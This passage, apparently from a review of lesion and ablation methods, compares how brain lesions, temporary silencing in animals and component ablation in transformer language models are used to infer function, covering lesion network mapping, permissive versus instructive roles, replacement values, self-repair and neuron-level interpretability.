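*Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applied MSA to data from 272 people six months after a stroke, when some of the early deficits may have recovered. The researchers recorded whether each person had weakness in the left arm or leg. They trained a model to predict this weakness from the damage to 150 regions and the rest of the brain, then used its predictions as the scores for 1,000 random orders of knockouts. They repeatedly merged the regions with the smallest contributions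 into the rest of the brain, as long as the rest of the brain made no significant contribution. Three bundles of fibres on the right side had the largest contributions: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract and a pathway from the cortex to the cerebellum.

This agrees with textbook anatomy, since the corticospinal tract carries movement commands from the cortex to the spinal cord and crosses to the other side on the way. However, *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* included only 30 patients with weakness on the left. The predictor classified 95% of patients correctly, but guessing that every patient was normal would have been right 89% of the time. The random orders also pass through combinations with about half the brain destroyed, which no patient in the sample could have survived. And because the corticospinal tract runs through the internal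 capsule, a stroke there tends to damage both, so the division of credit between them is uncertain.

### Lesion network mapping

Lesions in different places sometimes cause the same symptom, and no single region shows up in a map. Joutsa, Corp and Fox (2022), in *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization*, review a technique that looks for a brain circuit these lesions have in common. It uses a connectome, here a table of how strongly activity in each pair of brain regions is correlated in healthy people at rest. For each patient, researchers use this table to map the regions whose activity is correlated with activity at the lesion site. They then combine the maps to find the regions connected to most of the lesion sites.

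According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel was trying out the technique in December 2024 when he noticed that the published network for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression. The critique that followed was van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. It reduces the whole procedure to one formula:

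network map = the sum, over all patients, of M × C

C is the connectome, with one row and one column per region. M has one row per patient, marking the damaged regions. Multiplying M by C selects the rows of C for those regions, and the sum adds them up. Every study of this kind therefore adds up rows of much the same connectome.

A brain with three regions shows the consequence:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
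|---|---|---|---|
| Row for region 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Row for region 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Row for region 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Sum of all rows | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

If one patient has a lesion in region 1 and another in region 3, the map is 1.1, 1.4, 1.1. Region 2 has the highest value although neither patient has damage there. The same happens if the lesions are spread evenly over all three regions, whatever symptom the patients share, because region 2 is the best connected. In real data, van den Heuvel and colleagues found that 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, are enough to produce a map whose correlation with the sum of all rows is above 0.62.

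They then tested a published map made from lesions that had disrupted patients' sense of controlling their own movements. When they moved these lesions to random places 1,000 times, the new maps typically had a correlation of 0.75 or 0.84 with the original, depending on how they chose the places. They also re-analysed 102 published maps, 78 of which significantly resembled the sum of all rows.

The formula alone does not prove that every map must be the same. Different lesions select different rows, and van den Heuvel and colleagues themselves note that clustered lesions produce a map of the network they lie in. The average correlation between the published maps was 0.40, so the maps were not all the same. The more damaging result is that, of the 78 maps for which the researchers had lesion locations, 70 did not differ significantly from maps of random artificial lesions, even by a lenient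 standard.

Shan Siddiqi, who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the technique, and Michael Fox, one of its developers, replied in February 2026. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that they reanalysed their own data with the help of statisticians and concluded that the networks are specific to each disorder. Siddiqi argues that the critics misunderstood how researchers use the technique. In his own work, he compares the map for one symptom with maps for other symptoms, which should remove anything common to all of them, and he says the critics did not make this comparison.

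Van den Heuvel does not think such comparisons can solve the problem, because all the maps still come from one connectome. He argues that a mixed group of lesions from other disorders gives roughly the sum of all rows, so the comparison only shows that a map differs from that sum. But we would expect a map that depends on the symptom to differ from that sum. The dispute is partly about how large and how reliable the differences are, which we can't determine from the formula.

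Several researchers took positions in between. František Váša told Askham that the critique raised real concerns but had not shown that the maps contain no information about particular conditions. He also pointed to a 2020 study in which the technique failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke. Marvin Petersen, who uses the technique, said that its statistical tests had become stricter but that papers had not always made this clear. Fox agreed that his group had never published a clear guide. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, found that maps for unrelated conditions do converge, and thinks the shared pattern may be interesting in itself.

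Fox has also said that the most important test is whether the maps help patients, which clinical trials are now examining. A successful trial would justify stimulating the chosen target, but it would not show that the map is specific to the disorder, because stimulating a well-connected region might help with several disorders.

In a later reply, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the random-lesion test into the technique. They moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, while preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and typical overlap, and kept only the regions connected to more of the real lesions than chance would explain. Some regions passed this test for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, and most were plausible, such as the visual cortex for visual deficits. No regions passed for migraine,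 for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions or for artificial lesions. The published migraine network, one of the maps that van den Heuvel and colleagues had criticised, therefore failed the test, although it was based on only 11 locations.

The test shows that the lesions behind some symptoms are not randomly placed with respect to the brain's networks, but not that the connectome adds much information beyond the lesion locations. If most lesions that impair vision lie in or near the visual cortex, their combined map will highlight the visual network, and an ordinary map of where the lesions overlap might have led to the same conclusion.

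## Temporary and permanent lesions in animal brains

Researchers usually test stroke patients days, weeks or years after the damage, when the brain has had time to adjust. With animals, they can choose how soon to test, and can silence a region for a few minutes or hours and then let it work again. For several regions, animals lose a skill while the region is silenced but perform it well a few days after it is destroyed, although one would expect destruction to do at least as much harm.

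Part of the explanation may be diaschisis, which probably disabled the undamaged colliculus in Sprague's cats. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis in a Patient*, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow discussed the idea in 1897, first used the word in 1902 and gave it its present meaning in 1914. He thought function returns passively after less severe damage, as the diaschisis wears off. The word now covers several effects that need not share a mechanism, including reduced blood flow in distant regions, according to *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke*.

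Diaschisis makes a deficit hard to interpret. If silencing region A also disables region B for a day, testing the animal that day measures something closer to v(all but A and B) than to the intended v(all but A). The deficit then includes B's contribution as well as A's.

### A lever press and a song

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, looked for this error in two learned skills rather than in basic abilities such as seeing or walking, which an animal practises all day even when no one is testing it. A rat can practise pressing a lever only when it has access to one.

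The rats had learned to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, to get water, and each had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory had destroyed the motor cortex of trained rats, which still performed their sequences when tested 5 to 10 days later.

Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. The rats timed far fewer presses correctly and their paw movements became erratic, while injections of salt solution had no effect. The researchers estimated that the drug silenced a much smaller volume of brain than the lesions had destroyed. One rat received both treatments. Even the lowest dose of muscimol disrupted its skill, but 10 days after losing its motor cortex it pressed the lever as well as before.

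In five more rats, the researchers excited the motor cortex using optogenetics, which makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and then controls them with light. Pulses of light at the first press also disrupted the sequence, although the same pulses caused no visible movement in resting rats.

In zebra finches, a small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the region thought to generate the timing of the song. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs had the same structure as before. In five other birds, they silenced Nif with the drug muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. The syllable lengths matched those of birds that had lost HVC, which suggested that silencing Nif had disabled HVC. The same dose injected just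 above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect the song, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

An earlier study silenced Nif in adult birds without obvious effect on song structure. Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative, partly because the injected volumes were uncertain.

### Recovery in HVC

The researchers recorded HVC's activity in 11 birds while destroying Nif on the same side with an electric current. This required no surgery at the time, so the birds could sing again the same day. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in only four birds, and most of the results come from those four.

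HVC's activity between songs fell immediately and recovered over the following hours. The birds resumed singing after just over an hour on average, but some of their early songs were unrecognisable. By the second day after the lesion, their songs were back to normal. By the third day, HVC's activity during singing differed from its original pattern by no more than the normal drift in recordings. Across all 11 birds, HVC's activity changed more when more of Nif was gone, which suggests that the loss of Nif caused the change, not the current.

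These four birds could have relearned their songs by singing, but the birds with lesions on both sides did not sing at all until the second day, and the rats had no lever to practise on. Otchy and colleagues therefore conclude that the skills recovered without practice. The evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds, because nobody observed a deficit in those birds or in the lesioned rats during the first days, and it is only inferred from the other animals. Recovery was also incomplete in the birds with lesions on both sides, which still sang more slowly than before throughout the seven days of testing.

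The researchers suggest that HVC recovered through homeostatic regulation, in which neurons adjust their own excitability to keep their activity near its usual level. They modelled HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons. Each group excites the next, and all the neurons also receive input from Nif. Removing this input from the model causes many neurons to stop firing, so activity travels down the chain more slowly and often dies out before the end. A neuron that stays silent during a simulated song then lowers its firing threshold slightly, and one that fires too much raises it. After several thousand songs, activity reaches the end of the chain reliably again.

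The model predicts that songs will be slower and break off early after the lesion, and both happened in the birds with lesions on one side. But adjusting the neurons' electrical resistance or the strength of their connections worked about as well as adjusting the threshold, so the model does not identify the mechanism. Its neurons also adjust only during songs. The adjustment would have to continue between songs to explain birds that recovered before singing.

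A circuit can also recover its function without returning to its old activity. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently blocked the output of many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. Within 10 days the finches' songs no longer resembled the originals, but by about day 70 they were very similar again. HVC's activity at night was still well below normal.

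### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues use these results to distinguish two roles. A region is permissive for a behaviour if losing the region's activity immediately impairs the behaviour, even though the region supplies none of the information or computation that the behaviour requires. A region is instructive if it supplies essential information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. For example, the heating in a workshop is permissive for making a chair. If it fails, the carpenter stops work until he finds another way to keep warm, but the heating doesn't determine the chair's shape.

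On this account, Nif is permissive for an adult finch's song, and the motor cortex is permissive for the practised lever sequence. The same regions can be instructive for other tasks. Rats need the motor cortex to learn the sequence, and Nif helps young finches learn songs by imitation.

A temporary knockout can produce the same deficit whether a region performs a function or only permits another region to perform it. Combining many temporary knockouts into Shapley values does not solve this problem, because the permissive region will still receive credit for what the other region does. It is also unsafe to combine temporary and permanent knockouts in one table of coalition scores, because the score without a region can depend on how long that region has been disabled. An analysis of cooling and lesion experiments in cats may combine them this way.

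### When another region takes over

Recovery after a lesion does not prove that the lost region was only permissive. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out in *What can we learn from inactivation studies* that other circuits can probably take over the work of a region that was instructive before it was destroyed.

*Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex* (Hong, Lacefield and colleagues, 2018) reports a case that could fit either account. Mice learned to detect a pole with one whisker and release a lever to get water. Silencing the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers, made them worse at the task, though still better than chance. Removing the barrel cortex from 11 mice also impaired them the next day, but they had fully recovered by the second session. Trimming the whisker reduced their performance to chance, which showed that they were still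 using it.

Another eight mice rested for three days after the lesion but were still impaired in their first session, and recovered only after that. Unlike the rats and finches, they therefore needed renewed experience of the task to recover. Hong and colleagues lean towards temporary disruption as the explanation, although the need for experience might seem to favour a takeover by another region. They note that the impairment was only partial and that performance improved abruptly between sessions, with no sign of gradual relearning within them. In addition, mice that lost the barrel cortex before training learned the task as quickly as intact mice.

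Other whisker tasks give different results. In *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice*, barrel cortex lesions hardly affected how mice stepped over obstacles in the dark, even on the first day. But in *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex*, rats had to feel for a platform across a gap, and a week after the lesion the widest gap they could cross was 3 to 4 cm narrower. *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* also found that mice needed an intact barrel cortex to perform normally.

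The control of rapid eye movements provides better evidence for a takeover. In monkeys, both the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can trigger these movements. Destroying either region causes only temporary deficits. According to *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex*, monkeys that lost both could no longer move their eyes to visual targets and showed little recovery. In the long run, the two regions behave much like the picture's two hooks.

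*Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* describes an experiment in which large injections of muscimol, which temporarily silences neurons, into both colliculi abolished all eye movements towards visual targets. After permanent lesions of both colliculi, accurate but slower movements eventually returned. In *Methods matter*, Bell and Bultitude (2018) describe another experiment, in which researchers silenced the colliculus and electrically stimulated the frontal eye field. If the frontal eye field worked independently of the colliculus, the stimulation should have moved the eyes as usual. It often failed to move them at all, and when it did, the eyes landed less consistently. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one region can compensate for the loss of the other, but only after a delay.

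Destroying both regions does not show which of them produced the behaviour before the first lesion. The behaviour disappears whether B took over from A or B produced it all along and A merely kept B active. The barrel cortex experiments leave the same question open. When lesions also damaged the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper structure, the mice did not recover. The striatum may have taken over from the barrel cortex or been essential from the start.

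A lasting deficit can be misleading too, because surgery may destroy more than its target. Bell and Bultitude describe monkeys that had trouble learning that a reward had moved from one object to another after surgeons removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction. A toxin that killed the neurons there but spared the nerve fibres passing through caused no such trouble. Suctioning out a small strip to cut those fibres caused the trouble again, so the deficit came from disconnecting other regions.

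### Brief silencing, sustained silencing, and brief silencing again

In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) devised a test that uses reversible silencing to separate these explanations. They first posted the preprint on bioRxiv in May 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

Researchers trained mice to lick when they saw a faint striped pattern, and measured the contrast each mouse needed to detect it. Destroying the primary visual cortex on one side in seven mice made them much worse at detecting the pattern at first. They recovered substantially over the next week or so, but not completely. The lesions also killed many neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye, so the remaining deficit may not have come from losing the cortex alone.

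The main experiment used 13 other mice and three stages:

1. **Brief silencing.** Light silenced the visual cortex for a few seconds at a time, on a third of the trials, for six daily sessions.
2. **Sustained silencing.** The light stayed on throughout each session, which lasted about an hour, for six more days.
3. **Brief silencing again.** The researchers returned to silencing the cortex on a third of the trials.

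On two extra days between the stages, half the session used each kind of silencing. Between sessions, the cortex worked normally.

If the visual cortex is permissive, the mice should recover in the second stage as the region that performs the task adjusts to losing its input. Brief silencing should then no longer impair them, because that region no longer needs the cortex. Brief silencing should also have no effect if the mice have permanently relearned the task with another circuit. If the visual cortex is instructive and the mice use another circuit only while the cortex is unavailable, they should go back to relying on the cortex afterwards, and brief silencing should impair them again.

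Brief silencing impaired the mice in the first stage. By the end of the second stage, their detection threshold no longer differed significantly from their threshold on trials without silencing. When brief silencing resumed in the third stage, the deficit returned within the first half-session, and by the end of the stage it was as large as it was originally. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex is the default source of information for this task and that another circuit can substitute for it.

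It is less clear how quickly the mice recovered. In the text, Quintana and colleagues report recovery by the first full day of sustained silencing, but the p-values in their figure caption would mean the mice had not yet recovered significantly that day.

A permissive account could still explain the returning deficit if the other region's adjustment wore off whenever the cortex was working, but two results count against this. The cortex was working between the daily sessions of sustained silencing, so the adjustment should have worn off then and the mice should have started each session badly. Instead, they did about as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. This comparison could miss a readjustment that took only minutes. But if the mice could adjust that fast, they should have improved during their first half-session of sustained silencing, and they showed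 no significant improvement.

The silencing was also incomplete. In recordings from three mice, sustained light reduced activity in the visual cortex by 76%, so the mice may have learned to use the weak signal that remained. If so, the visual cortex would still be instructive, but the evidence for a substitute circuit would be weaker. The mice with lesions did recover substantially, though, which suggests that such a circuit exists.

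The test may not work as well for other regions. The finches' songs took more than a day to recover from the loss of Nif, so an hour of silencing a day might produce no recovery, and the third stage would be uninformative. Destroying a region may also trigger compensation that silencing does not. Quintana and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice regained the ability to tell tones apart within hours of losing the auditory cortex, but did not recover it during equally long optogenetic silencing.

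### Inferences from acute deficits and recovery

| Acute deficit | Later recovery | Example | What one can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Barrel cortex, stepping over obstacles | The behaviour does not need the region while the rest of the brain is intact | Whether the region is a backup |
| Yes | Yes, without practice | Nif, adult song | The rest of the brain can produce the behaviour, and the region is probably permissive | Whether another region took over without practice |
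| Yes | Yes, but only after renewed experience | Barrel cortex, detecting a pole | The rest of the brain can produce the behaviour after some experience | Whether the region did the work before the lesion |
| Yes | Yes, but brief silencing causes the deficit again | Visual cortex, detecting faint patterns | The region is probably instructive, and the animal can temporarily manage without it | Which circuit substitutes for it |
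| Yes | Yes, and brief silencing is now harmless | None here | The behaviour no longer depends on the region | Whether the region was permissive or the animal permanently relearned the task |
| Yes | Little or none | Frontal eye field and superior colliculus together, eye movements | The rest of the brain did not compensate in the time allowed | Whether the regions were instructive, and whether the lesion also damaged passing fibres or connected regions |

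## Ablation and self-repair in artificial neural networks

An ablation in an artificial network takes effect at once, cuts no passing fibres and can be reversed at any time, so it avoids most of the problems with lesions in animals. Two problems remain. The investigator has to replace the missing activity with some value, and a badly chosen value causes extra damage. The rest of the network then processes altered input, which can hide part of the loss. The measured deficit can therefore be too large or too small, and the investigator can't tell which from its size alone.

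Recent work on both problems mostly concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer takes the current sum as its input and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a block of neurons called the MLP block processes each token separately. After the last layer, the network rescales the sum and converts it into a score for every token that might come next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many of these studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components.

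### What to put in place of a component

GPT-2 small correctly continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, used texts like this one to compare replacement values for all 156 of the model's components.

Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it adds, including any part that is the same for every text. Suppose a neuron always adds about 5, and the later layers work properly only when that 5 is included. Zeroing the neuron then causes a large deficit, even though the neuron carries no information about the text.

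Replacing a component's output with its average keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what varies from text to text. But the average may be a value that the component never produces. If a neuron outputs −1 half the time and +1 the other half, its average is 0, a value the later layers have never received from it.

A component's output on another text is a value it really produces, but it carries information about the wrong text. If a head's output indicates that the answer is "John" and the investigator replaces it with the head's output on a sentence about David, the later layers receive evidence for "David" alongside other evidence for "John".

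Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information, from spoofing, the insertion of false or contradictory information. Their example is a network that chooses between two answers and relies on one component to tell which is right. If an ablation only deleted that information, the network should give each answer a probability of one half. If the investigator instead inserts the component's value from the opposite case, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of one, which is much worse than an even split. Spoofing can also combine signals that never occurred together in training, producing a state that the later layers were not trained to handle. This resembles diaschisis in a brain, because the deficit then includes the failure of intact parts.

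Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They find this constant by training it while keeping the network's weights fixed. Because the constant is the same for every text, it removes the component's information about the particular text. Any other replacement that ignores the text does at least as much damage, and Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing.

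Many researchers instead take the replacement value from a matched text that differs only in the names. This avoids most contradictions because nearly all the tokens are the same, but it also leaves in place whatever the two texts have in common. The texts must also line up token for token. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city" shifts every later word by one place, so the replacement values for those words come from the wrong positions.

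| Replacement value | Agreement with matched texts (rank correlation) | Deficit under the best constant, as a share of this method's deficit (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 11% |
| Average | 0.83 | 33% |
| Value from another text | 0.83 | 18% |
| Constant that does least damage | 0.91 | 100% |
| Value from a matched text | 1 | 89% |

If Li and Janson are right about the excess, then for a typical component about eight ninths of the deficit from zeroing comes from the zero itself. The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. Zeroing and matched texts give rankings that agree only moderately, so a list of the "most important heads" may depend heavily on that choice. The table doesn't show which ranking is correct. Li and Janson regard matched texts as the best of the earlier methods, but a high correlation with them only means that two methods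 agree. The best constant has the smallest deficit by definition, and because training fits it to the task, it may help the network in ways the original component never did.

The outcome score in these tests measured how closely the damaged model's predictions matched the intact model's, rather than how often they were correct. The intact model therefore always has the best possible score. Ablating a component that makes predictions less accurate would still lower the score, so no analysis of these scores could reveal that the component does harm.

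The choice of replacement values presumably matters even more when estimating Shapley values, because sampling random orders involves coalitions in which half the network is ablated and the replacement values can all be inconsistent with one another. Ghorbani and Zou used averages for their image filters. The best constant for one component may depend on which others are ablated, so anyone using optimal ablation would have to decide whether to train new constants for each coalition.

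### How a deficit can understate a head's effect

Spoofing makes deficits too large. The opposite error arises because later parts of a transformer receive the sum that the ablated part would have changed. Suppose head A adds 4 points directly to the score for "John". The following steps then take place within one pass through the network:

1. The investigator ablates head A, and its 4 points disappear.
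2. A later head, B, normally adds 1 point for "John". With A's contribution missing from its input, it adds 3.
3. A later MLP block normally takes 2 points off whichever answer is in the lead. The lead is now smaller, so it takes off only 1.
4. The score for "John" has fallen by 4 and risen by 3, so the deficit is 1.

Head A's direct effect is the 4 points it adds to the final scores with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the 1 point the network loses after the later parts adjust. The deficit measures the total effect, so it is a poor estimate of how much A adds in the intact network.

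Researchers call this self-repair. The rescaling at the end of the network can contribute to it even if no later component changes what it adds. Suppose the final sum has 6 units pointing towards "John" and 8 units at right angles to them, for a total length of 10. Dividing by the length gives "John" a score of 0.6. If an ablation removes 3 of the 6 units, the length drops to about 8.5 and "John" gets 0.35. Dividing by the old length would have given 0.3, so the drop in length offsets about a sixth of the loss.

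### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues described self-repair in 2022 while tracing how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John. When they ablated the name movers, the heads that copy the right name into the prediction, other heads began copying it. Heads that normally make the right name less likely also had a weaker effect. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that networks with backup parts perform better during training.

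In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled out dropout as a necessary cause of self-repair. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a person played, and ablated its layers one at a time, substituting values from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the deficit was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect the reverse if an ablation only removed a layer's own contribution and disrupted whatever depended on it.

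In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss, leaving a deficit of only about 30% of the direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation. Nearly all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP blocks suppressing the answer less, so little of it came from other attention heads replacing the ablated ones.

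A layer's direct effect is not a safe substitute for the deficit caused by ablating it. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect, so a ranking by direct effect would put them at the bottom even though they matter because later layers use their output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of the recovery to the final rescaling and part to small groups of late neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

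### Opposition that is there all along

Self-repair was puzzling because networks seemed to have a response to damage they never encounter. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training itself might occasionally break components, which would reward robustness, but they stressed that this was conjecture. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation, that the compensating components do the same thing with or without the ablation.

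A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on when a signal is lost from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal by degrees. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to values between their activity for the true statement and their activity for the false one, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict at every setting:

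contribution = own part + slope × dose

The dose is 1 when the core neurons have their normal activity, 0 when they are halfway between the two statements and so favour neither verdict, and −1 when they have the activity of the opposite statement. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The researchers fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the contributions at two others. The median error was within 9% of the unit's range. Fifty-two of the slopes were negative, which means that those units contributed more to the right verdict as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that they could test on the Mary and John task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

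The dose scale also shows what ordinary replacement values do. Suppose a core neuron's activity is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner. Replacing either value with the average, 4, removes the difference. Zero lies beyond 3 on the "false" side, so it instead pushes the model strongly towards "false", which is the wrong verdict on the true statement and the right one on its partner. When the original statement is true, a value taken from another statement leaves the signal roughly unchanged if that statement is also true, and reverses it if that statement is false. Two studies of the same neuron could therefore report different amounts of self-repair because they unknowingly gave different doses.

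The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, at least for this task, but "counterweight" covers two arrangements that a knockout study needs to distinguish. A unit with an own part of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing at the normal dose and 1 when the signal is gone, like the second hook behind a picture. A unit with an own part of 0 and the same slope subtracts 1 at the normal dose and contributes nothing when the signal is gone, like the closed shutter in front of the lamp. The two have the same interaction term, but ablating only the later unit changes nothing in the first arrangement and raises the score in the second. Some of the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested were inert in the intact model and others worked against the verdict, so both kinds probably exist.

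The question remains open for other reasons too. The researchers chose the 81 units because their output favours or suppresses words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere in the network. They studied only one task and one word of output. Rescaling could also still matter for ordinary ablations, although they report that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, which looks like a correction to Rushing and Nanda. They swapped a neuron's signal for the opposite one, which need not make the sum any shorter, whereas removing a whole head may.

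*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found persistent opposition between whole layers without ablating anything. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The researchers compared layers' contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for contributions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were unrelated or reinforced each other. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared about a fifth of the way through in one model. When the researchers changed how much a layer added, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

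If the next layer always cancels part of a contribution, then removing the contribution also removes the cancellation, and the deficit will be smaller than the direct effect. But this can't fully explain self-repair. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2, one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find the cancellation pattern. And in the Chinchilla example, the compensation for layer 18 came from layer 20, not from the next layer.

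### Compensation without learning

The network's weights stay the same in all these experiments. The compensation happens in the same forward pass as the ablation, and the original behaviour returns in full when the ablation ends. The finches' songs, by contrast, recovered through hours or days of adjustment by the surviving neurons.

Developers can also train a network further after removing a part, for example to make a smaller model. The remaining parts may then learn to do things they didn't do before, as may have happened in the mice that recovered only after renewed experience of their task. The score after such training is no longer v(all but i) for the original network. It measures how well a network can learn to perform without the part, which is weak evidence of what the part did.

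Backup relationships also change during ordinary training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in one layer of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that help it disambiguate words from context. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage to the layer's output than ablating either one alone. By the end of training, ablating one particular head did nearly as much damage as ablating both. The heads run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output within that layer or could have compensated for its loss there. The division of work between them had changed during training.

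Further training can also lower a score without removing the ability behind it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than delete it.

### Neurons, heads or learned features

The studies above ablated layers, heads and neurons, and each choice has drawbacks. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that whole layers are probably too coarse to reveal everything of interest. Heads and neurons are easier to link to a single function, but there are many more of them, and they are more likely to compensate for one another when one is ablated.

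For several years, many researchers thought that individual neurons were the wrong parts to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers instead trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, and hoped that each feature would have one meaning. An investigator can then ablate features instead of neurons.

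Learned features are only an approximation. Anything the second network fails to reproduce is missing from the list of features, so it can't be ablated using that list. Patrawala and colleagues add that the next layer may remove a feature found in one layer's output. The feature's presence there is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it later.

Opinion moved back towards neurons in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its own classic examples, including one that Cammarata had helped to publish. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main function,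 and another 7% or so had two related functions. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the running sum. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, this neuron has one function, but ablating it could impair answers to questions about both computer security and the Bible. Someone who tested only one of these subjects might mistake the neuron for a specialist in it, as with the "Donkey Kong transistors" in the microprocessor.

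Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Knocking out one neuron at a time may therefore show almost no deficit for any of them, even when the neurons are interpretable.

Estimates also differ on how many neurons matter at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that, like Mixtral, sends each token through only some of its experts. For each token, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this leaves out a sub-network that every token passes through. With that sub-network included, the same rule keeps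 about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

The reply then applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still holds the older view that neurons contribute to several features in ways that depend on context.

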